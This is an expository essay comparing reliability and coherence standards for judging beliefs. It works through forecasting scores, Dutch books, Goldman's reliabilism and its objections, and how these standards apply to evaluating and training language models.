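# Reliability or Coherence: Two Standards for Judging How AI Systems Reason and Form Beliefs

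## Two ways to judge a reasoner

There are two established ways to judge how well people and machines form beliefs from limited information. Under the reliability standard, a belief is only as good as the process that formed it, and a process is good if it usually produces true beliefs in the environment where the reasoner uses it. Under the coherence standard, beliefs are good if they fit together, meaning they obey the rules of logic and probability and change in the right way when new evidence arrives. Philosophers and psychologists developed both standards for judging people. Researchers now apply them to AI systems, mainly language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language), and the two standards can lead to different judgments of the same system.

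Suppose two forecasters work in a town where it rains on 80% of days. Every morning, Ruth announces a 10% chance of rain and a 90% chance of no rain, while Owen announces an 80% chance of rain and a 30% chance of no rain. Ruth's numbers add up to 100%, as they must when exactly one of two things will happen, but they are badly wrong. Owen's add up to 110%, so they can't both be right, but a resident deciding whether to take an umbrella should still listen to him because his numbers are much closer to how often it rains.

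Each of these numbers is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Ruth's credence in rain is 0.1 and Owen's is 0.8. The accuracy of a credence is its closeness to the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so on a wet day Ruth misses by 0.9 and Owen by 0.2. To compare forecasters over many days, an evaluator needs to turn these misses into a single figure, and meteorologists found it surprisingly hard to agree on one. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described a controversy more than half a century old, much of it over what scale of goodness to use. The measure that now carries Brier's name is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities $p_i$ and the outcomes $x_i$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if not):

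$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Lower is better. In the rainy town, the expected Brier scores on the claim "it will rain today" are

$$\text{Ruth: } 0.8 \times (0.1-1)^2 + 0.2 \times (0.1-0)^2 = 0.65$$

$$\text{Owen: } 0.8 \times (0.8-1)^2 + 0.2 \times (0.8-0)^2 = 0.16$$

Someone who said 50% every day would score 0.25, which is much better than Ruth's score. Owen's 0.16 is the best score anyone could get by giving the same number every day. The scores for the claim "it will not rain" are almost the same. Ruth gets 0.65 again, and Owen gets 0.17, which is 0.01 worse because he said 30% where 20% was right.

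Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if claims made at 70% confidence come true 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. Owen is perfectly calibrated on rain, but his forecast is the same every morning, so it cannot help anyone tell a wet day from a dry one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) raises the same objection to the way researchers test AI systems, because a model that always reports its overall success rate as its confidence is perfectly calibrated yet gives no information about any particular question. A third forecaster, Ines, can tell a little about the day's weather from the sky. On three days in four she says 95%, on the remaining days 35%, and rain follows at exactly those rates. She and Owen are equally well calibrated, but her Brier score is better, at about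 0.09 to his 0.16, because the score rewards telling the days apart as well as getting the frequencies right.

Coherence, by contrast, concerns how credences relate to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) gives the example of someone who believes more strongly that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. We can see that something is wrong without rolling the die. A set of credences is coherent if a single assignment of probabilities to all the possible outcomes would produce every credence in the set. Ruth's credences pass this test but Owen's fail, and a bettor trading at Owen's odds could lock in a profit whatever the weather (philosophers call this a Dutch book). Passing is easy, though. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) points out that a forecaster who is certain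 that every stock price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

A well-calibrated reasoner must be coherent if the evaluator checks each claim separately, but not if the evaluator pools many different questions, as evaluators usually do. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, quoted in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (Dunwoody, 2009), holds that calibration implies coherence. He is right when claims are checked separately, since the frequencies of wet days and dry days add up to one. But suppose the evaluator pools three claims that a forecaster judges every morning: it will rain, it will not rain, and the sun will rise. Exactly two come true each day, so a forecaster who answers "two-thirds" to everything is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, yet gives rain and no rain a combined probability of 133% instead of 100%.

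### Correspondence and coherence in human judgment

Researchers who study human judgment call these two standards correspondence and coherence. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond borrowed the terms from philosophical theories of truth to make sense of a field whose findings seemed contradictory. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, quotes Hammond's 1996 description of the two camps. Correspondence researchers study whether judgments match the facts and rarely ask whether the thinking behind them was rational. Coherence researchers study whether the thinking is internally consistent, regardless of whether the judgment is accurate. Hammond claimed that people tend to look incompetent in coherence research and well adapted in correspondence research, so how well people appear to reason depends heavily on which standard is used.

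Work on base rates illustrates this. A base rate is how common something is in a group, such as the share of engineers. In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people the proportions of lawyers and engineers in a group, gave them descriptions of individual members, and asked how likely each was to be a lawyer or an engineer. Changing the proportions barely affected the answers. It should have affected them much more according to Bayes's theorem, the rule for combining a base rate with specific evidence. This "base-rate neglect" became a standard example of human irrationality.

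Dunwoody, Goodie and Mahan (2005) used a correspondence test instead. Their subjects earned points by predicting which of two events would occur in a simulated environment, with the help of a cue. They had 200 rounds of feedback before the 100 rounds that counted. For some subjects, the base rate stayed stable while the cue's accuracy varied; for others, the cue's accuracy stayed stable while the base rate varied. Subjects with a stable base rate gave the answer it favored 56% of the time, compared with 37% for those with a varying base rate. A further experiment made one source of information more rewarding over the long run. Subjects followed the base rate 69% of the time when it was more rewarding but less consistent than the cue, and 26% of the time when it was more consistent but less rewarding.

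So people seem to use base rates roughly to the extent that they help. This result is more flattering than the 1973 finding but doesn't overturn it. Dunwoody reports that the same training failed to improve people's answers to Bayesian word problems. The subjects had learned what worked in one environment but had not become more coherent.

It is less clear how closely accuracy and coherence are related in general. In a 2005 study of medical risk estimates, Mary Adam and Valerie Reyna found that experts on sexually transmitted infections could be close to the facts on some judgments while making large coherence errors. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, however, "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of accurate prediction, matched or beat less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on tests of coherence. Both results are consistent with accuracy and coherence being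 separate abilities that some of the same habits improve.

Hammond's terms have also broadened in meaning. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, traces how "correspondence", which Hammond used to mean empirical accuracy, came to cover speed, economy of effort and even biological fitness, while "coherence" widened from the fit among a person's own judgments to their fit with a formal model. Polonioli would drop both words and contrast following rules with achieving goals. This seems sensible for decisions, which can succeed or fail in many ways. For beliefs, the narrower sense of "correspondence" is more useful, because whether a belief is true is a separate question from how quickly it was formed.

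The reliability standard keeps Hammond's original sense of correspondence but evaluates the process that produces judgments instead of each judgment alone. On a dry day, Ruth's credence in rain earns a Brier score of 0.01 and Owen's earns 0.64, so Ruth looks like the better forecaster if that day is all we consider. Only their scores over many days can show whose method is better, and the result depends on which days and which town we include.

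### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Some of the disagreement about the two standards comes from people answering different questions.

Suppose Owen arrived at a credence of 80% by going through old weather records, and a neighbor arrived at 80% by drawing a number from a hat. Their credences are equally accurate, but most people would say that only Owen's is justified. According to process reliabilism, the philosophical theory behind the reliability standard, this is because counting past cases tends to lead to accurate beliefs and drawing from a hat does not. Defenders of coherence think justification depends instead on how beliefs relate to one another. On either view, an accuracy score alone can't show whether a belief is justified, because Owen and his neighbor would get the same score.

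Truth is the obvious aim for a reasoner, but Dunwoody argues that any list of criteria should also include reaching one's goals, and that a false belief can sometimes serve a goal better than a true one. The usual argument is that some errors do more harm than others. If missing an opportunity is far worse than a false alarm, evolution may favor a mind that sees opportunities that aren't there. But a reasoner can account for this difference in harm when deciding what to do, without changing the credence. A builder who could lose a load of fresh concrete has good reason to cover it on every doubtful morning, but no reason to think rain is any likelier than 80%. Someone who cares only about truth might still try to be coherent as a means to it, on the theory that consistent believers make fewer mistakes. Whether that theory is correct for reasoners with limited time and memory is partly an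 empirical matter.

An evaluator has to know what happened to score accuracy. Hammond noted that often "no test of empirical accuracy may be available in principle or fact", and coherence has a large practical advantage in those cases. Andrews and Sarkar asked a language model to forecast a stock's return on a single trading day two, five and ten years in the future. Nobody can check the accuracy of the forecasts yet, but the researchers could immediately measure how inconsistent the forecasts were with one another.

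Such a check is useful even to an evaluator who cares only about accuracy. Owen's two numbers cannot both match the frequencies, so the evaluator knows before seeing any weather that at least one of them is wrong, though not which one. Incoherence proves that there is an error somewhere, but Ruth's numbers are coherent and could still be wrong. The fact that an evaluator can check coherence therefore doesn't show that coherence is what makes beliefs good.

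### Why the choice matters for AI

The choice of standard matters in practice for AI systems because a model can do well on one test and poorly on the other. Andrews and Sarkar had 15 language models forecast next-day stock returns and measured incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee, per unit staked, by betting against each model's probabilities. That profit was about 100 times larger for the least coherent model than for the most coherent one, while the Brier scores, which measure accuracy, all fell between 0.197 and 0.216. The two rankings mostly agreed (a rank correlation of 0.91), so more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but the Brier scores alone gave little indication of how large the differences in coherence were. This is probably partly because next-day returns are hard for anybody to predict, which keeps the accuracy scores close together.

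The opposite failure also occurs. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes a model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, that showed almost no measurable incoherence but was also nearly certain on most of the questions. Credences close to 0 and 1 fit together easily whether or not they are right, much as Ruth's do.

Developers can also train a model toward either standard. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for accuracy by having it state its confidence with each answer. The model earned one point for a correct answer and lost the squared gap between its confidence and the result, a Brier penalty. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the average gap between confidence and success rate was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers, and the share of correct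 answers was about the same. Coherence also improved, but on unfamiliar kinds of question the model's confidence in rival answers still added up to more than 100%.

Training toward coherence is attractive because it needs no answer key. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes penalizing a model by the size of the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against its probabilities, which a computer can calculate from the model's own responses. Some evidence suggests that this general approach can also improve accuracy. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) lists several methods that have matched ordinary training on correct answers without using any. However, those methods start from a model that has already learned a great deal from text, so it already contains true information for coherence training to organize.

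Without such an anchor, the results can be poor. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) favor training for consistency in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, but they warn that a model can satisfy a consistency measure with useless output, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They advise against using the measure alone. Dragonevskiy had a similar problem when training small models to avoid sure losses. The models became much more coherent, but half of the training runs ended with credences that carried no information. Adding a calibration term, which requires knowing some of the answers, fixed the problem.

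## Justifying beliefs by the reliability of the process that formed them

The reliability standard arose partly from the failure of an older project in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Empiricist philosophers had tried to show that science rests entirely on sense experience. Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, separated this project into two tasks: proving statements about physical objects from observations, and translating them into statements about experience. He thought proof was impossible because even a modest generalization covers more cases than anyone has observed. He thought translation was impossible too, because a typical statement about the world has observable consequences only in combination with many others.

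Quine proposed studying how people actually get from observation to theory. A human being receives a "meager input", such as patterns of light on the retina, and produces a "torrential output", a description of the three-dimensional world and its history. Epistemology would become "a chapter of psychology" that studies how the input leads to the output. Earlier philosophers would have called this circular, because psychology is one of the sciences they wanted to justify. Quine replied that the circularity matters only to someone who still hopes to deduce science from observations. Anyone who just wants to understand how observation leads to theory can use whatever science is available.

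Psychologists describe how people think, including how they think badly, while epistemology is supposed to tell us how we ought to think. Christopher Hookway, in *Naturalism and Rationality*, considers this a more serious worry about Quine's approach than the complaint that he ignored skepticism. Bredo Johnsen, in *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"*, points out that Quine worked on normative epistemology both long before and long after the 1969 essay. The essay itself contains no test for telling good reasoning from bad, but Alvin Goldman supplied one ten years later.

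### Goldman's theory, step by step

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) wanted to explain why we count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified, without using any term that already implies justification. This excluded "has good grounds", "has reason to believe" and "knows", but allowed "believes", "is true", "causes" and, if it meant how often something happens rather than how well the evidence supports it, "is probable".

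This restriction makes the theory naturalistic. Goldman explains justification using only facts that an observer could in principle establish without first judging anybody's reasons: what a person believes, what caused the belief, and how often beliefs with that kind of cause are true. If we say instead that a belief is justified when the believer has good evidence, we still have to explain what makes evidence good.

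The cause of a belief matters to its justification because even a belief that could not be false can be unjustified. Goldman gives the example of Nelson, who believes a complicated mathematical truth as a result of utterly confused reasoning. Goldman then compares causes that seem to make beliefs unjustified (wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalization) with causes that seem to justify them (perception, memory, good reasoning). The first group mostly produces errors and the second mostly produces truths, and he concludes that justification depends on this difference.

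Suppose a hiker sees an animal thirty yards away and believes it is a mountain goat. The theory evaluates this belief as follows.

1. The input is the stimulation of the hiker's eyes. Goldman counts only events inside the thinker, because he takes justification to depend on how well people handle the information that reaches them.
2. The process is whatever turns inputs of that kind into beliefs, here something like recognizing a large animal at close range. It has to be a repeatable type, since a single event has no success rate.
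3. The output is the belief that the animal is a mountain goat.
4. The success rate is the share of beliefs produced by this process that are true. For a process $\pi$ in an environment $E$,

$$R(\pi,E)=\frac{\text{number of true beliefs that } \pi \text{ produces in } E}{\text{number of all beliefs that } \pi \text{ produces in } E}$$

5. The belief is justified if $R$ is above some threshold.

Goldman left it vague how reliable a process must be to justify a belief, because he thought the ordinary idea of justification is vague. The threshold must be below 100%, so some justified beliefs are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it well above 50%. Justification also comes in degrees. A hiker who glimpses a mountain goat briefly from far away is less justified in believing it is a goat than one who sees it clearly, and beliefs formed from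 such glimpses are wrong more often. It is difficult to decide how broadly to describe a process, because a description that fits only one case gives a success rate of either 0% or 100%. This is known as the generality problem.

Reasoning and memory need a separate rule. If Owen, the forecaster who relies on old weather records, reasons carefully from falsified ones, his conclusion may well be false through no fault in his reasoning. Goldman therefore asks whether reasoning or memory is conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually produces true beliefs when it starts from true ones. A belief that results from reasoning is justified if the reasoning is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it started from were themselves justified. Those beliefs eventually trace back to processes, such as perception, that don't start from beliefs.

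Goldman acknowledged in a note that a chain of reliable steps can be unreliable as a whole. Suppose a belief is the product of seven steps, each of which is right 90% of the time, and an error at any step makes the final belief false. The final belief is true only $0.9^7$, or about 48%, of the time, even though every step passes the reliability test. Goldman replied that he was describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem. This defense is reasonable for a theory about ordinary judgments, but anyone who wants to rely on the final belief should measure the success rate of the whole chain.

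Because justification on this theory depends on a belief's history, people can have justified beliefs that they cannot defend. Someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence is still justified in believing it after forgetting the evidence. A person can also lose justification by ignoring evidence. Goldman describes Jones, whose parents tell him, falsely but convincingly, that his memories of being seven are almost all mistaken. Jones goes on trusting these memories, which are accurate. Goldman thinks Jones is no longer justified, because he could have used a reliable process, taking proper account of what his parents said, that would have led him to give the beliefs up. Goldman therefore adds a condition to the theory to exclude such cases.

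### Strategic reliabilism

Goldman set out to describe the standards people already use, but the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout want better ones. In *Strategic Reliabilism* (2008), they evaluate ways of reasoning instead of individual beliefs. They count reasoning as excellent when it is robustly reliable, feasible for the person doing it, and directed at problems that matter.

In their example, a professor named Susan has to predict which applicants will succeed in graduate school. She gives a lot of weight to letters of recommendation and almost none to where applicants did their first degree; a colleague may do the opposite. To compare the two strategies, we apply each to a representative sample of the applicants Susan can expect to see and count how often it is right. This is Goldman's success rate with the environment made explicit, since it measures how often a strategy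 is right when a particular person uses it on the problems that person actually meets.

A strategy is robust if it applies to many problems and works about equally well on each kind. Human color vision is usually reliable but less so under artificial light. We could judge colors more accurately by refusing to judge them under artificial light, but we would then answer fewer questions and have to check the lighting each time. Bishop and Trout accept that such trade-offs exist and that they depend on the time it takes to learn and use a strategy. Researchers on ecological rationality study when strategies that take little time are also accurate.

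The most disputed part of Bishop and Trout's theory is its requirement that problems should matter. Ram Neta called the theory a "mongrel" for mixing practical concerns with the pursuit of truth, and argued that reliability is enough. Bishop and Trout reply with the example of a man who reasons very reliably about the distance between his shoelaces while forgetting to eat and walking in front of cars. They don't think he reasons as well as someone equally reliable who is working out how to prevent a nuclear war. It seems clearer to say that he reasons well about the wrong thing. An evaluator can judge how accurate a strategy is without deciding whether its subject deserves anyone's time.

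The philosopher Alan Goldman objected in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that the theory would make David Hume's essay on the immortality of the soul bad reasoning, because its conclusion depresses people. Bishop and Trout answer that significance depends on the problem, not the solution. Whether the soul is immortal is an important question even if the answer is unwelcome.

### Simple rules against experts

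The main evidence for this approach comes from statistical prediction rules, formulas that combine a few measurements into a forecast. Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, describe one that estimates the price of mature red Bordeaux from the age of the vintage and the weather in the region where it grew. It takes the form

$$P = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + w_3c_3 + w_4c_4$$

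where each $c$ is a measurement and each $w$ is a weight that statisticians choose to fit past prices. The formula accounted for 83% of the variation in auction prices. That figure shows how well the formula fits the prices and does not compare it with the judgment of wine experts.

To compare experts with formulas, we need studies in which both predict the same outcomes from the same information. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reported on 20 such studies and found that the formulas did at least as well as the experts. Researchers kept repeating the comparison, on subjects ranging from football games to liver disease. Meehl wrote in 1986 that he could hardly find half a dozen studies that showed "even a weak tendency in favor of the clinician", and by 1991 there were about 140 studies. Experts rarely did better than formulas, but some of the studies were ties, so formulas did not always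 do better either.

The formulas can be simple. Giving every measurement the same weight works nearly as well as calculating the best weights when the measurements are informative and overlap somewhat, and when even the best formula is only moderately accurate, as is usual in predicting human behavior. The person building the formula mainly needs to choose the right measurements and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

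Experts can sometimes improve on a formula by noticing when it doesn't apply. If a formula predicts how often a man goes to the movies each week, and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. But experts who are allowed to override a formula find too many exceptions like this. Bishop and Trout cite several studies in which such experts made worse predictions than the formula would have made alone.

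Not all of their evidence is this strong. In a book on the same subject, they claim that interviewing candidates makes predictions about them worse, and call this one of the most robust findings in psychology. Alan Goldman checked the four studies they cited. One, from 1947, had mixed results, two concerned only success in medical school, and he could not find the fourth because the reference was wrong. He suggested that interviews might still help in choosing salespeople or teachers. His criticism considerably weakens the claim about interviews but does not affect the much larger body of studies that directly compare formulas with experts.

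Those comparisons support judging predictions by their record. A formula has no insight into a patient and cannot explain its forecast, so someone who thinks good judgment requires insight has to explain why we should prefer a clinician who is wrong more often. But the comparisons concern predictions that we can later check, so they don't establish that reliability is what makes beliefs in general justified. Buckareff (2008), in *Strategic Reliabilism and the Replacement Thesis in Epistemology*, argues that Bishop and Trout leave too many of the core questions of epistemology unanswered for their theory to replace the traditional subject.

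### The deceived reasoner

If reliability is necessary for justification, people who are systematically deceived about their surroundings have almost no justified beliefs about them. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* describes two women, Norma and Vicki. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki is her exact psychological duplicate, but she floats in a vat while a computer gives her the same experiences. Nearly everything Vicki believes about her surroundings is false, but she has no way of finding this out, and she responds to her experiences exactly as Norma does.

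Most philosophers who have written about such cases think Vicki's beliefs are just as justified as Norma's, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*. If they are right, an unreliable process can produce justified beliefs. Stewart Cohen, who first published the problem with Keith Lehrer in 1983, argued that justification is a normative notion and we should not hold people responsible for "circumstances beyond [their] ken".

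Some reliabilists deny that Vicki is justified. They agree that she is rational and blameless, but we often excuse people who could not have known the relevant facts without concluding that what they did was permissible. In *Why There is No Justified Belief at Demon Worlds*, Thomas Senor adds that philosophers need a notion of justification mainly to explain what turns a true belief into knowledge, and that only something strongly connected to truth could do that.

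In 1988 Goldman proposed a compromise, calling Norma's beliefs "strongly" justified and Vicki's "weakly" justified, meaning blameless but unreliable. Laurence BonJour objected that this does not explain why the two women seem equally justified. Blamelessness also does not capture what is good about Vicki's beliefs. A victim of brainwashing may be blameless too, but Vicki appears to be doing better than such a victim because she is responding sensibly to what she seems to see.

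Other reliabilists keep the judgment that Vicki is justified and count successes somewhere other than in her vat. Goldman's 1979 paper already contained two versions of this idea. The first counts only environments that nobody has deliberately arranged to fit or frustrate our beliefs. But people rearrange their environments all the time, and Graham objects that on this version we would lose our justification at night when we turn on the lights. The second uses the success rate in the actual world, where vision works well. This gives the wrong answer for imaginary creatures who detect "clairvoyance waves" as we detect light. Their sense would not work here, but surely it could give them justified beliefs where they live. The same example led Goldman to abandon a third version, published in 1986, which counted success in worlds that match our general beliefs about this one.

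The most promising reply is to measure reliability in normal conditions. Tyler Burge proposed that the normal conditions for perception are those that explain how our perceptual states came to represent what they do. Graham's version appeals to functions. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts' pumping is part of why hearts exist today. In the same way, he argues, human perception has the function of reliably producing true beliefs, and its normal conditions are those in which it acquired that function. Vicki's perception is reliable in those conditions, even though she is no longer in them, and so is the clairvoyance of the imaginary creatures. On this view, trial-and-error learning can produce functions too, as natural selection does.

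But why should success under normal conditions justify a belief formed under abnormal ones? Graham compares this with Scottish banknotes, which would buy coffee in Glasgow, but that doesn't make them worth anything in a New Jersey café that won't take them. He answers that justification comes in several grades. Vicki has the lowest grade, which requires only that a process with the right function is working as it should. Norma also has a higher grade, because she is in normal conditions. The grades above that require that the belief is true and that the believer would not easily have gone wrong.

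Graham's distinctions explain why people disagree about Vicki but do less to settle who is right, since someone who thinks she is unjustified can accept all of them and still refuse to call the lowest grade justification. The lowest grade doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe Vicki's reports about her surroundings, because they need to know how often she is right where she is now. The normal-conditions view is more useful for judging whether a reasoner has a fault, because it lets us say that Vicki's perception is working properly and the problem is the vat.

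Michael Bergmann goes further in *Externalist justification without reliability* (2004). He thinks the example shows that justification does not require reliability at all, and he defines justification by proper function instead.

### The reliable clairvoyant

In 1980 BonJour published an example meant to show that reliability is also not enough. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his own possession of it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City, with no image or feeling to support the belief. A reliable process produced the belief, but BonJour thought Norman was not justified in holding it, and many readers agree.

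One reply is that Norman, like Jones, ignores something he should have considered. Adults know that beliefs which appear out of nowhere are usually worthless, so Norman could have dismissed this one. Goldman briefly suggested this kind of reply in 1986, and *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) develops a version based on doubts about the source of a belief. But BonJour stipulated that Norman has no evidence against his power, and it is debatable whether general knowledge about stray beliefs counts as such evidence.

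Bishop and Trout require that people acquire a way of reasoning through something that tends to produce reliable ways of reasoning, such as careful reflection or normal development. Clairvoyance caused by a brain lesion would not qualify, and neither would a good strategy adopted out of wishful thinking. Jack Lyons similarly requires that beliefs not based on inference come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints. He suspects that readers of BonJour's example picture Norman's clairvoyance as the result of radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank.

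Goldman later offered a different kind of explanation, that people keep rough mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, and clairvoyance resembles items on the bad list, such as extrasensory perception. That may be why readers call Norman unjustified, but it doesn't show that they are right. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour's case against theories like Goldman's depends on a highly questionable idea of what it takes to be a rational and responsible believer.

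The reply about origins fits people's reactions best, because it explains why the creatures with a natural sense for clairvoyance waves seem justified when Norman does not. But origins matter much less once there is a record to examine. If Norman wrote down his hunches and found that they were always right, he could infer that the next one was probably right too, and nobody would object to that belief. A friend who kept the record could rely on Norman's hunches even if Norman had never seen it. The example therefore shows that a reliable reasoner may have no good reason to trust its own answers, but not that other people would be wrong to trust them.

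### From a success rate to an "ought"

Suppose a formula has diagnosed 90% of cases correctly and a doctor 70%. It does not follow by logic alone from these past results that the doctor ought to use the formula. This is the same objection made to Quine, but here it applies to theories that do offer a standard.

Goldman defended defining justification in factual terms by comparing epistemology with ethics. A utilitarian holds that an action is right if it produces at least as much happiness as any alternative. That is a factual condition, but utilitarianism is still a theory about what is right. Similarly, Goldman gives the factual conditions under which a belief deserves a favorable evaluation. The comparison shows that a theory can be about norms even though it defines them in factual terms, but it doesn't explain why a high success rate should guide anyone's reasoning.

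Bishop and Trout try to explain this by appealing to what they call the Aristotelian Principle, that people who reason better tend to get better results in the long run. They also point to cases in which relying on a record of past success is plainly good advice. For example, people who plan a project usually imagine the steps, estimate the time for each, and finish late. The Sydney Opera House took ten years longer than its planners expected. Bishop and Trout recommend starting from how long similar projects took and adjusting only for what is unusual about the new one.

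Stephen Stich objected that false beliefs sometimes have better results than true ones. He cited studies in which unrealistically optimistic HIV patients coped better and became ill more slowly. If good results make reasoning good, these patients were reasoning well. Bishop and Trout answer that good reasoning usually leads to good results, but not always. When they say how people ought to reason, they mean the best way to find out the truth, and moral or practical considerations can outweigh that "ought".

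This leaves a conditional "ought": if you want the truth about something, you should use the most reliable method available to you. A doctor making a diagnosis obviously does want the truth, so the figures of 90% and 70% give a strong reason to use the formula. But a success rate cannot give someone a reason to care about the truth if they don't already.

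## Justifying beliefs by coherence with logic and probability

Under the coherence standard, a reasoner has to meet three requirements. Its outright beliefs must be logically consistent, so it should never believe a set of claims that cannot all be true. Its credences must obey the probability axioms. It gives credence 1 to anything that must be true and 0 to anything that cannot be, and when two claims cannot both be true, its credence that one or the other holds is the sum of its credences in each. Finally, it must respond to evidence by conditionalization. If $C$ stands for its old credences and it learns $E$, its new credence in any claim $X$ is

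$$C_{\text{new}}(X)=C(X\mid E)=\frac{C(X \,\&\, E)}{C(E)}$$

This is its old credence that $E$ and $X$ are both true, divided by its old credence in $E$. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the barometer will fall overnight and a 40% chance that it will fall and rain will follow. If the barometer falls, the forecaster's credence in rain should become 0.4/0.5, or 80%.

People who accept the two rules about credences are called Bayesians. A reasoner can follow these rules without looking at the world, so it isn't obvious why somebody who wants the truth should care about them. The two best-known arguments for following them concern bets and accuracy.

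### A sure loss and a needless error

Suppose a forecaster, Tess, has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't, so her credences add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

The argument from bets, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, treats a credence as a fair price for a bet. If Tess has a credence of 0.60 that it will rain and 0.60 that it will stay dry, she should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if it rains and 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if it stays dry. If a bettor sells her both, she pays 1.20, gets back 1 whatever the weather, and loses 0.20. If her credences had added up to less than 1, the bettor could have made a sure profit by buying the tickets from her instead.

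Tess could refuse to bet, and then her credences would cost her nothing. Defenders of the argument reply that the bets only expose a fault that was already there, since the two tickets together are worth 1 and her credences imply a price of 1.20. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't explain why the fault matters to someone who cares about truth and not money.

The accuracy argument does without money. Add up the squared gaps between Tess's credences and the truth for both claims. If it rains, the total is

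$$(1-0.6)^2+(0-0.6)^2=0.16+0.36=0.52$$

and if it stays dry the total is 0.52 again. Someone who gave 0.5 to each claim would score $0.25+0.25=0.50$ in either case. Tess can therefore work out, knowing nothing about the weather, that a different pair of credences is certain to be more accurate than hers.

### From the example to the theorems

De Finetti proved that, for any finite list of claims, a reasoner's credences are incoherent if and only if a bettor can find a set of bets that wins whatever happens.

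Andrews uses this theorem to measure how incoherent a set of credences is. Let $p_i$ be the credence in claim $i$, let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if claim $i$ is true in outcome $j$ and 0 if it is false, and let $b_i$ be the number of tickets on claim $i$ that the bettor buys, with a negative number for tickets sold. The largest profit that the bettor can guarantee per unit staked is

$$L(p)=\max_{b}\;\min_{j}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,(x_{ij}-p_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}|b_i|\le 1$$

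The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome $j$. The bettor chooses the stakes that maximize profit in the worst outcome, and the limit on total stakes prevents the profit from growing just because the bets are bigger. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently when the list of outcomes is not too long. Against Tess, the bettor does best by selling half a ticket on each claim, which guarantees a profit of 0.10. For coherent credences, $L$ is always zero.

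The two measures come apart when we add Owen and Ruth, the forecasters from the town where it rains on 80% of days:

| Credences in rain / no rain | Summed squared error if it rains | Summed squared error if it is dry | Sure profit per unit staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tess: 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Even odds: 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Owen: 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.05 |
| Ruth: 0.1 / 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0 |

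The accuracy argument generalizes too. De Finetti had a version of the result for squared error, and in 1998 the philosopher James M. Joyce used a result of this kind to argue that incoherent credences are defective simply as attempts to represent the world. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved it for any continuous scoring rule that is "proper". A rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by announcing what they really think. Someone who thinks a claim is 60% likely expects a squared error of 0.24 from announcing 0.6 and a slightly larger one, 0.2425, from announcing 0.65. For any such rule:

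1. If a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast has a lower error in every possible outcome.
2. If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every possible outcome.

The proof for Tess can be pictured in a square, with the credence in rain along the bottom and the credence in no rain up the side. The ideal credences are at the corner (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't. The coherent pairs are the points on the straight line between those corners. Tess is off the line at (0.6, 0.6), and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The path from Tess to that point meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem her squared distance from either corner is the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that corner plus her own squared distance from the line, or $0.50+0.02$. With more claims the line becomes a many-sided solid, and other proper rules measure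 distance differently, but Predd and colleagues show that moving to the nearest coherent point still brings the forecast closer to every corner.

The result depends on how we measure error. If we add up the plain gaps instead of the squared ones, Tess's errors total 1.00 whatever happens, the same as for 0.5 and 0.5, and no pair of credences beats hers in both outcomes. So a defender of the argument has to explain why only proper rules count. Joyce argued in 2009 that every coherent set of credences is the uniquely rational response to some body of evidence, and that under an improper rule, a person who held some of those sets would expect another set to be at least as accurate. The philosopher Alan Hájek criticized this argument and Richard Pettigrew defended it. Proper rules also have a practical advantage. Under the plain gap, a forecaster who thinks rain is 60% likely can expect a better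 score by announcing 65%, so anyone who relies on the forecasts would get exaggerated ones.

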